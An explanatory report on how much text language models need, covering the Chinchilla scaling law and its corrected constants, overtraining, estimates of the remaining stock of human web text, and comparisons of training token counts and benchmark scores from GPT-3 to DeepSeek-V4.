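# Forecasting data efficiency in language models as training text runs short

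## What is data efficiency in a language model?

A language model is more data-efficient if it needs less text to reach a given level of ability. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, a word or fragment of a word, from the tokens before it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each token in a huge body of general text. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside the network, to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Later stages train the model to follow instructions or work through problems, but pretraining uses most of the text.

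Loss is the average error of these predictions. To calculate it, researchers take a sample of text that the model has not trained on, find the probability the model gave to each correct token, and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5% for the correct token, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15%. Such small differences matter. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters and found that loss closely tracked the average score on a set of knowledge, reading and mathematics tests. The lower the loss already was, the more a further small drop improved accuracy.

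One method is more data-efficient than another if it reaches the same loss, or the same benchmark score, with less unique text. Developers count tokens at different stages. Raw tokens are the text as collected, before filtering. Unique tokens are the distinct text that remains after filtering and is used for training. Training tokens are everything the model processes, including repeats. Suppose a developer collects 100 trillion raw tokens, keeps 10 trillion after removing spam and duplicates, and trains on those for three epochs, or full passes. The run has 10 trillion unique tokens and 30 trillion training tokens. A developer who announces only the 30 trillion discloses very little about how much human writing the model needed. Synthetic text, which a model writes, complicates the count further because it adds training tokens that no person wrote.

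### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the number of training tokens. The best-known one takes its name from Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built at DeepMind to test it. They trained over 400 smaller models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses to

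L = E + A·N^(-a) + B·D^(-b)

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no amount of scaling can remove, because language is partly unpredictable. A·N^(-a) is the extra loss from a model being too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and B·D^(-b) is the extra loss from training on too little text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law assumes the model sees every token exactly once, so D counts both unique tokens and training tokens. When a developer repeats text, the two counts differ and the formula needs amending.

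*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) revised the constants by reconstructing 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitting the curve. The new values were E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366, whereas the original fit had b = 0.285. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected constants fit the points better but are still imprecise, with a standard error on B of more than half its value. With b at 0.366, each doubling of the text removes about 22% of the remaining data penalty.

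Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the run, follows from the same two quantities:

C ≈ 6·N·D

For each token of training text, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the algorithm works out the correction. With the compute budget C fixed, a bigger model must therefore train on less text. The compute-optimal split between the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D is the one that gives the lowest loss L. At that split, D grows as C^(a/(a+b)) and N as C^(b/(a+b)), where a and b measure how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow, respectively. Since a and b are nearly equal, both exponents are close to one half.

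The square root is easier to see from the ratio of tokens to parameters. Call it k, so that D = k·N. Then

C = 6·N·D = 6·D²/k, and therefore D = √(k·C/6)

If k, the number of training tokens per parameter, stays fixed, four times the compute requires twice the tokens and twice the parameters. With k = 20 and Chinchilla's 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, the formula gives 1.39 trillion tokens, close to the 1.4 trillion Chinchilla was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with one trillion parameters would need 221 times as much compute and 21.2 trillion tokens, about 15 times as many as Chinchilla. Compute can therefore grow much faster than text under this rule, but it cannot grow indefinitely while the stock of human text barely grows.

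Before 2022, developers followed an older law from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, under which ten times the compute called for 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens, so text was a minor concern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and Kaplan's partly to the older study's use of one fixed training schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they were. Their correction raised the ratio to about 20 tokens per parameter, which increased the demand for text.

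The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues implies a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the two other estimation methods in the 2022 paper. The faulty fit had implied about 70. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the published parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives for the same architectures. When they refitted the law with each set of counts, the ratio stayed near 20, falling by only about one token per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute. But both checks reuse the 2022 runs, none of which exceeded 16 billion parameters, and at least one other group, cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, found that cleaner text lowers the best ratio. Twenty is a good rule of thumb for ordinary web text, but the square-root rule is more reliable because it requires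 only that the ratio stay constant.

### Overtraining

Most developers now deliberately ignore the compute-optimal ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. That ratio minimises training compute but leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is about 2·N operations for every token the model reads or writes, regardless of D. A developer who expects heavy use can therefore reduce total compute by training a smaller model on far more text than the compute-optimal amount, a practice called overtraining.

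Sardana and colleagues calculated how much compute a developer can save by training a smaller model on more text. In one example, a compute-optimal model of 30 billion parameters will process 10 trillion tokens over its working life. A model of 13.6 billion parameters can match its loss if it trains on 2.84 times as much text. Training then takes about 29% more compute (13.6/30 × 2.84 = 1.29), but each token processed in use takes 55% less, and the total falls by 28%. These figures rest on the faulty 2022 constants and will change under the corrected ones, but the smaller model will still use less compute overall. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 750 billion parameters, far larger than any in that family.

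*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reports that a scaling law fitted to small runs could predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, 32 times the compute-optimal amount. Sardana and colleagues trained their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and some larger ones on up to 1,000. Loss kept falling throughout, but more slowly than a law fitted only to ordinary ratios would predict, so such a law overestimates how much the last trillions of tokens in an overtrained run reduce loss.

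Overtraining uses up the supply of text faster. By the square-root formula, a tenfold higher k at the same compute multiplies the token requirement by √10, or about 3.2. The developer uses more text now to save on electricity and chips later, which makes sense only while text is plentiful.

### The data-efficiency multiplier

The data-efficiency multiplier is how many times as much unique text the baseline method would need to match the new method's loss. It is a better unit for comparing methods than the reduction in loss, because the value of a given reduction depends on the starting loss.

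Assume that the developer picks a good model size for each amount of text, so that loss depends on unique tokens alone:

L = E + A·D^(-0.235)

The exponent is the middle of the range of 0.23 to 0.24 that Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fitted to corpora of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. Everything above the floor E is the reducible loss. Now let a new method, with the same D tokens, cut the reducible loss by 10%. The baseline would need some larger amount D′ to do as well:

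A·D′^(-0.235) = 0.9·A·D^(-0.235)

D′/D = 0.9^(-1/0.235) = 0.9^(-4.26) ≈ 1.57

The new method matches the old method trained on 1.57 times as much text. In general, the multiplier is (A_old/A_new)^(1/b), where b is the data exponent. Because b is small, modest cuts in reducible loss give large multipliers. A 20% cut is equivalent to training on 2.6 times as much text, and a 50% cut to about 19 times as much. Doubling the text removes only 15% of the reducible loss, which explains why developers want so many tokens.

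It also makes the multiplier sensitive to the estimated exponent and floor. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.366, the same 10% cut is worth 1.33 times the text. With the exponent of 0.13 that Sardana and colleagues got from their runs at up to 100 tokens per parameter, it is worth 2.25 times. The floor has to be estimated because nobody observes it directly. If the baseline reaches a loss of 2.90 and the new method reaches 2.80, a floor of 1.90 makes that a 10% cut and a multiplier of 1.57, while a floor of 1.70 makes it an 8.3% cut and a multiplier of 1.45. A multiplier measured at one corpus size carries over to another only if both methods share the same floor and exponent, so a published multiplier is hard to use without its exponent and corpus size. Kim and colleagues found that their recipes roughly do share them, on corpora nearly ten thousand times smaller than the one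 behind Llama 3.

### Better text, more learning, less compute

A model can improve because its text is better, because the method extracts more from the same text, or because the developer uses compute more cleverly. People call all three efficiency, but they change the demand for text in different directions.

Better text has more to learn in each token. Suppose that a strict filter keeps one raw token in ten and that the model then needs only half as many training tokens. At the same model size, training compute halves, but the developer must collect five times as much raw text. Whether this counts as progress on scarcity depends on whether raw or unique tokens run short first. A 2026 essay from the research group Epoch AI defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or better data, so the filter does count as progress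 in compute. The essay's author suspects that better data accounts for most of the measured gain, but is unsure whether the numbers add up.

Data efficiency means learning more from the same text, and the multiplier should measure only that. The comparison must therefore use the same kind of training text and the same held-out sample for both methods. Computer code, for example, is more predictable than conversation, so changing the corpus changes the lowest loss a model could reach, and a lower loss may then have nothing to do with the method.

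Compute efficiency is how few operations a method needs to reach a given level of ability. It can rise while data efficiency falls, as it did with Chinchilla. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. A slightly better optimiser explains a small part of the difference. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from the older split of compute between parameters and tokens to Chinchilla's reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters.

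The corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues make it possible to price the exchange in both directions. The losses below are calculated from those constants, with C = 6·N·D:

| Run | Parameters | Unique tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.30 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 2.00 |
| Compute-optimal run with Gopher's loss | 46 billion | 0.92 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 2.00 |
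| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.40 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla's loss with half the text | 170 billion | 0.70 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla's loss with a quarter of the text | 1.04 trillion | 0.35 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.97 |

A compute-optimal model would match Gopher's loss with half the compute and three times the text. A developer could match Chinchilla's loss with half its text and about 22% more training compute, but the larger model would need 2.4 times as much compute to process each token in use. With a quarter of the text, training would take 3.7 times the compute, and below roughly 190 billion tokens no model, however large, would reach that loss.

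The last row is probably too optimistic. Its model has about 0.3 training tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues had to exclude from their fit five runs with fewer than 0.4, some of which had losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute. All the models in the table are also larger than any in the fitted data, which end at 16 billion parameters. In practice, researchers who want to save text seldom just enlarge the model and train on the text once. In one distillation run, in which a small model learns from the output of larger or combined ones, Kim and colleagues turned 209 million tokens of web text into 33.4 billion training tokens for a 300-million-parameter model. That took 160 times the compute of a single pass, not counting the compute used for the teachers.

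## How much human text is left to train on?

Using many times the compute to learn more from the same text makes sense only if new text is hard to find. The best-known estimate of how much text exists comes from *Will we run out of data?*, a 2024 Epoch AI study by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues. It puts the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and gives an 80% chance that training sets will grow to that size between 2026 and 2032.

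### From web pages to 300 trillion tokens

The calculation starts with the indexed web, the pages that search engines can find. To estimate its size, Villalobos and colleagues picked 100 words, from common to rare, and compared the number of results Google reports for each with the share of pages containing it in a large sample of the web. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index would hold about 250 billion pages, which was the median estimate across the 100 words. The 95% interval ran from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The result counts are uncertain because Google's interface for programmers, which the team used, returns about twice as many results as the ordinary search page.

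The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that supplies most open training sets. One token takes up about four bytes. So

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median is 510 trillion raw tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It is higher than the simple product, probably because the team simulated the whole range of each input, and the range for bytes per token (two to five) extends further below four than above it.

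Two adjustments follow. Much of the web is too poor to train on, and the team judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of it, once they had removed duplicates, without hurting the model. A model also learns something from reading the same text again, so the team counted each usable token between two and five times. Values near the middle of both ranges reproduce the headline figure:

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion

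The 300 trillion figure therefore includes repeated text. It corresponds to about 100 trillion unique tokens, which is the better number to compare with the size of a developer's corpus.

Page length and bytes per token are measured, the page count is inferred from search results, and the two adjustments are judgements. The adjustments have changed the estimate more than anything else. In 2022 the same group estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up by 2024. Two years later its estimate was 30 times higher, although the web had barely grown. Other researchers had meanwhile found that carefully filtered web text can train better models than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that models benefit from training on the same text more than once, which raised it another two to five times.

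As a check, the team estimated that internet users uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024 and about 3,100 trillion over the life of the internet. This method doesn't depend on Google, but it includes posts on closed platforms, so it gives only an upper bound for the indexed web.

### When training sets would reach that size

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways and gave each equal weight. The first extends the past trend. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest training set four years later would have 10 × 2.4⁴ ≈ 330 trillion tokens, which is why the median date is 2028.

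The second projection starts from a forecast of training compute and applies the square-root rule with 20 tokens per parameter. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 410 trillion tokens, and the team also expected runs of that size in 2028. Projected growth slows after about 2030 because electricity, chip production and money limit compute. If developers overtrain by using five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, the date moves forward to 2027. At 100 times the compute-optimal ratio, it would have been 2025, but no developer has disclosed a run that came close to using the whole stock that year.

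The supply of text grows so slowly that it hardly affects the date when training text runs out. The plain text on an average page has grown by 2% to 4% a year since 2013, and the number of internet users is growing at a similar rate. The size of Google's index has shown no upward trend for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones arrive. The team allowed for growth of 0% to 10% a year, and at its central guess of 3%, the web's text would double in about 23 years. If the true rate were 20% instead of 10%, the stock after a decade would be 2.4 times as large, but training sets grow by that factor in one year.

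Newer figures for the web are partial. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at over 300 billion pages and probably more than 100 trillion tokens, with 3 to 5 billion pages added every month. This increases the page count by 12% to 20% a year, but the archive collects many pages repeatedly. When it held 250 billion pages, only about 75 billion had distinct addresses.

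Estimates of compute growth have risen since the 2024 study. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI elsewhere gives a 90% interval of four to six times. At fivefold growth, compute-optimal demand for text grows about 2.2 times a year. The largest run that Epoch AI lists there is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a hundredth of the compute at which the stock would run out. At four to six times a year, compute would reach that level in 2.6 to 3.3 years, so the date again falls in 2028. Both calculations use the same stock estimate, so their agreement does not test it.

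Compute growth may also slow. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. That spending also has to pay for running the models. If training compute grew only threefold a year from Grok 4 onwards, the date would move to late 2029.

### What developers have disclosed and what they assert

The largest clearly disclosed training sets, both from April 2025, are those of Meta's Llama 4 (30 trillion tokens) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (36 trillion), according to Epoch AI's table. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025), which republishes the series, defines these sizes as unique data points. Llama 3 had 15 trillion tokens a year before Qwen3, so the record grew 2.4 times in 12 months, the same rate as in the forecast. Epoch AI reports faster growth,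 3.7 times a year, but its table goes back to 2010, when some training sets had fewer than a million words. From GPT-3 to Qwen3, growth was about 2.5 times a year.

The same table lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025, and 23 trillion for the smaller model released the same day. This sixfold gap probably reflects how the figures were estimated more than a real difference in the amount of text. The table also ends in August 2025, and developers of the strongest models mostly don't publish these figures.

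Qwen3's corpus is about a third of the estimated 100 trillion unique tokens. If the record corpus size kept growing 2.4 times a year, it would have passed 100 trillion tokens around the middle of 2026. Further growth would then have to come from repeating text or from text outside the estimate. No published figure shows whether a corpus has passed 100 trillion tokens.

Developers' public statements go much further than these numbers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a machine-learning conference in December 2024 that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end" because "we have but one internet", according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. The Decoder reported that he called this limit "peak data". His view deserves some weight because he had seen OpenAI's training from the inside, but neither report gives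 a figure.

Musk went further in a livestream in January 2025. TRT World reported him saying that "We've exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" in AI training, and that this happened in 2024. He gave no figures either. The largest training set disclosed that year had 18 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the estimated stock of unique text, so the claim is wrong for public text as a whole unless undisclosed sets were several times larger. It could be true of books, papers and other carefully edited writing, since 18 trillion tokens is more than the 10 trillion of high-quality text in the 2022 estimate.

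An OpenAI spokesperson told Nature in December 2024 that the company uses public data, non-public data from partnerships, synthetic data and data from AI trainers. The statement did not include how much data OpenAI gets from sources beyond the public web.

### What enlarges or shrinks the stock

Each change to the stock of text is easiest to judge by how far it moves the date when the stock is fully used. With demand growing by a factor of 2.4 each year, multiplying the stock by F delays that date by log(F)/log(2.4) years, so ten times as much text delays it by 2.6 years.

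Private text is the largest addition to the supply. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the total text on closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram by dividing each platform's text by its share of web traffic. The estimates ranged from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens depending on the platform, and they settled on 760 trillion. Meta's messaging apps carried about 100 billion messages a day in 2020, averaging 5.66 words, which the team converted to 4.5 tokens each, or 165 trillion a year. This conversion seems to be wrong, because the team's own rule of about 0.8 words per token gives about seven tokens per message and about 260 trillion a year. The team thought that even all closed platforms and messages together would delay running out of text by only about a year and a half. Rival companies hold this private text, much of it is low quality, and training on private messages would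 be a serious breach of privacy.

Transcribing speech would add relatively little training text. Users upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 9.5 trillion seconds over ten years. People speak 100 to 160 words a minute, or roughly two to three tokens a second. If every second of that video contained speech, the transcripts would hold 20 to 32 trillion tokens. That is about the size of one large training set in 2025, but only 4% to 6% of the raw indexed web, and it would delay the shortage by a few weeks at the current pace. Models can also train directly on images and video, which the team roughly estimates at 300 trillion and 1,350 trillion tokens, respectively. Those estimates depend on how many tokens of text a picture is worth, which is very uncertain.

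The estimate may undercount text in languages other than English. About 45% of pages in Common Crawl are in English, but one survey puts English at only 20% of web content. If the survey is right and Common Crawl misses the rest, the stock is up to 2.25 times larger, which would delay the shortage by a little under a year. The shortage is already much worse for a developer who needs text in one particular language. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, puts Chinese at 1.3% of web content, which would be less than 7 trillion tokens of the indexed web before filtering. Stan also reports that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

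Publishers are also restricting crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Shayne Longpre of MIT and his colleagues examined the best and most-used web sources in three large cleaned datasets. Nature reported that the share of tokens behind restrictions on crawlers rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024. These figures are measured, but they cover only the best sources. If the whole stock of text shrank by a third, it would run out about half a year sooner. The effect is probably larger than that, because the restrictions fall on the text that developers most want and have the greatest effect on writing that nobody has yet collected.

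Machine-written pages reduce the share of human text on the web. According to Kumari's *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?*, the Pew Research Center analysed nearly 490,000 web pages and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of those in its July 2026 sample, and on more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. These signs are statistical and cannot prove who wrote any single page. Older text is mostly unaffected, but if a third of new text comes from machines, a web that grows 3% a year gains only about 2% in human writing.

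### Why model progress has not slowed

Language models have kept improving quickly. The frontier score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and gets feedback on its answers, and this takes a lot of compute but little new human text. Recent progress is therefore weak evidence of how much text is left, though it does count against the claim that a shortage would stop progress altogether.

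It is unclear how far developers have shifted their effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) quotes him as saying that companies now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, but he was relying on "what people say on Twitter".

The 2024 study's median date for exhausting the supply of human text is still ahead, so it did not predict that progress would have visibly stalled by now. The loss formula also has no point at which improvement abruptly stops. A developer who cannot double the training text misses the next drop in loss but can recover part of it with a larger model. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that enlarging models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens could sustain slowing progress for another three to six years.

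Developers' purchases may be a better sign of scarcity than benchmark scores. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese trade report from July 2026 on AI companies buying up used books, describes single orders of 1,000 to 1 million copies and booksellers whose sales rose fivefold within months. Books in one widely used collection average about 140,000 tokens, so a million books of that length would add 0.14 trillion tokens, or 0.4% of Qwen3's training set. Companies that buy books for so few tokens presumably want better text than the web offers, or text they can use with less legal risk.

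## Did models need fewer tokens for the same ability after GPT-3?

Training sets have grown about a hundredfold since GPT-3, but the fewest tokens needed to reach a fixed score, such as GPT-3's, could still have fallen. Developers with more chips and plenty of cheap text will use more of it, even if their methods need less for the same ability. They publish training token counts for some of their models, but the minimum for a fixed score has to be estimated by comparing models that differ in many other ways.

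### Tokens and scores since 2020

The exam-style test MMLU is the most convenient measure because developers have reported it for most of this period. Random guessing scores 25%, and human experts average 89.8%. Every score below is "5-shot", meaning the prompt contains five solved examples before the question. GPT-3's size and token count come from OpenAI's report, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Its score and the rows for Gopher and Chinchilla come from Hoffmann and colleagues. The later rows come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on two models.

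| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 67.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | 1,900 | 69.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 210 | 83.6% |
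| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion (13 billion active) | 32 trillion | 113 (2,500 per active parameter) | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion active) | 33 trillion | 21 (670 per active parameter) | 90.1% |

The DeepSeek models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many sub-networks, and the model sends each token through only a few of them, so the number of active parameters is much smaller than the total. The Llama 3 scores are for versions that Meta had tuned to follow instructions, whereas the other scores are for models that had only been pretrained.

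Other recent token counts fall in the same range. In 2025 Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion. DeepSeek trained its newest model on 45 trillion (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026).

From GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, training tokens rose 110-fold. Training compute rose much less. Using active parameters in C = 6·N·D, GPT-3 took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 9.7 × 10²⁴, which is 31 times as much. A compute-optimal run with GPT-3's budget would have used about 1.0 trillion tokens, and one with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's budget about 5.7 trillion. The 110-fold rise is therefore the product of three factors:

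- 3.4 from correcting GPT-3's shortage of text
- 5.6 from the larger compute budget
- 5.8 from training beyond the compute-optimal ratio

The last factor is the least certain because the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from ordinary models and may not apply to the active parameters of a mixture of experts. But all three factors reflect how developers chose to spend their compute, and none implies that a given score now requires more text.

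### The fewest tokens for a fixed score

Each row of the table gives only an upper limit on the tokens needed for its score. OpenAI showed that 300 billion tokens are enough for 43.9%, but a better training recipe might have reached that score with 50 billion. No later model in the table used fewer tokens than GPT-3, and no model after Chinchilla matched its 67.6% with fewer than 1.4 trillion tokens. Taken at face value, the table shows no fall in the number of tokens needed for either score.

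Comparing models trained on the same number of tokens is more informative. Gopher and GPT-3 were both trained on 300 billion, yet Gopher scored 16 points higher. Gopher was also 60% larger, but the corrected Chinchilla constants predict that the extra size would lower the loss by only about 0.01. The predicted loss gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is nearly three times as large, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher. Gopher's extra size should therefore account for about three of its 16 points over GPT-3, leaving around 13 to be explained by better text or better training. With Gopher's text and training methods, matching GPT-3's score would almost certainly have taken fewer than 300 billion tokens, though how many fewer is unknown.

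A second pair of models gives mixed results. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) described Meta's first family of Llama models. The largest had 65 billion parameters and used 1.4 trillion tokens, about the same as Chinchilla. It scored 84.2% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a short passage, while Chinchilla scored 80.8%. On MMLU, however, it was a few points behind Chinchilla. Touvron and colleagues suspected this was because their corpus had only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while the corpora of Chinchilla and its contemporaries had up to two terabytes of books. Whether data efficiency improved between 2022 and 2023 depends on the benchmark, and much of the change came from which texts the developers chose.

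### What distorts the comparison

Overtraining makes the minimum number of tokens needed for a given ability look higher than it is. Llama 3 8B scored slightly above Chinchilla with 11 times as many tokens and only about a fifth more training compute. Meta accepted the extra training to make the model cheaper to run. Touvron and colleagues had already found that their 7-billion-parameter model kept improving beyond one trillion tokens, about seven times the compute-optimal number. Meta went further with Llama 4. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a compilation of published specifications, gives about 40 trillion tokens for the smaller model, Scout, and 22 trillion for Maverick, which has nearly four times as many parameters in total. (Epoch AI's table has a single figure of 30 trillion for the family.) It is partly true that small models need more text than large ones to reach a lower score, but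 the difference in these counts mostly reflects the cost of running the models.

Synthetic text and distillation have the opposite effect. Microsoft's small Phi models learned largely from text that other models wrote, so their token counts leave out the human text those other models learned from. Distillation causes a similar omission. According to *AdditiveLLM* (2025), a paper on predicting manufacturing defects, Meta used the output probabilities of the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models when it pretrained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Each of the larger models had learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which the small model's count excludes. The table has a milder case of the same problem, since Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama 3 models after pretraining. Some of the 8B model's 69.4% may therefore come from a larger model.

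For V4.1, DeepSeek tried to filter out the output of weaker models and poor machine translations, which it treats as "implicit duplication" because they mostly restate existing information. The 45 trillion tokens may still include useful model-written text, but DeepSeek does not say how much.

Benchmark questions can also leak into training text, which raises a score without raising ability. OpenAI searched GPT-3's corpus for overlaps with its tests, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining would have cost too much. OpenAI later found that a significant minority of one reading test, LAMBADA, was in the training data, with a negligible effect on the score. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that leakage might inflate Chinchilla's scores because its corpus was larger, and they gave more weight to tests such as MMLU, where they thought the risk was lower. A larger corpus is more likely to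 contain test questions, so leakage probably favours later models.

Training on text that resembles a test can also raise scores. When Meta added the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, to the last phase of Llama 3 8B's pretraining, the model's scores on held-out problems rose by 24.0% and 6.4% respectively. The 405B model's scores barely changed. For the released models, Meta kept benchmark training sets out of the high-quality text it used in that phase, but developers who publish less may not have done the same.

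MMLU no longer separates the best models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored above the human expert average, and the V4.1 report no longer includes the test. MMLU may therefore understate the gain from more training text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on twice as many tokens as Llama 3 405B but scored only 2.8 points higher. Harder tests show larger differences between models. DeepSeek's previous base model, V3.2, scored 87.8% on MMLU, only 2.3 points below V4-Pro, but it trailed by 8 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version (65.5% against 73.5%), and by 27 points on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions (28.3% against 55.2%).

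Two models with the same score on one benchmark may not have the same ability. V4.1-Flash matches V4-Pro on MMLU-Pro, at 74.1%, with a third of the parameters and 36% more training tokens, but it scores 13 points lower on SimpleQA Verified. A smaller model probably has less room to store facts, and more training text does not fully make up for that.

The way a test is run can affect a model's score as much as its training does. When Llama 3 8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, with no solved examples in the prompt, its MMLU score rose from 69.4% to 73.0%. That gain is twice its lead over Chinchilla.

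The largest gap in the evidence is at closed laboratories. Meta's comparison puts GPT-4 at 85.1%, GPT-4o at 89.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 89.9% on the same 5-shot test, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how many tokens they used to train these models. If one of them reached 89% with 5 trillion tokens, it would be the best evidence of rising data efficiency, but outsiders would have no way to know. The table therefore includes the leading models among those with disclosed training details, which are not always the most capable models overall.

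### Training, unique and raw tokens

Most developers report only training tokens, and the size of the trend depends on the unit. OpenAI's report lists GPT-3's five data sources and the number of epochs on each. The model went through less than half of its filtered Common Crawl text (0.44 epochs of 410 billion tokens) but went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. Counting each source at most once gives about 240 billion unique tokens out of 300 billion processed. The same calculation for the largest LLaMA models gives about 1.2 trillion out of 1.4 trillion. From GPT-3 to these models, unique and training tokens both grew about fivefold.

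Later reports do not allow the same calculation. DeepSeek's count of 45 trillion training tokens for V4.1 includes repeated passes over some sources, but the company's report does not give the number of passes for each. About 5.6 trillion of the tokens, or one-eighth, come from material that combines images and text. The number of distinct tokens of human writing is therefore below 45 trillion, possibly far below.

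Counting raw tokens changes the comparison most. OpenAI started from 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text and kept 570 gigabytes, or one part in 79. If both sizes refer to text compressed in the same way, the 400 billion or so tokens it kept came from about 32 trillion raw ones. By that measure, OpenAI processed about as much text for GPT-3 in 2020 as DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on in 2026. The raw text came from 41 monthly crawls that often collected the same pages, so much of the reduction must have come from removing duplicates, and the number of distinct raw tokens was smaller.

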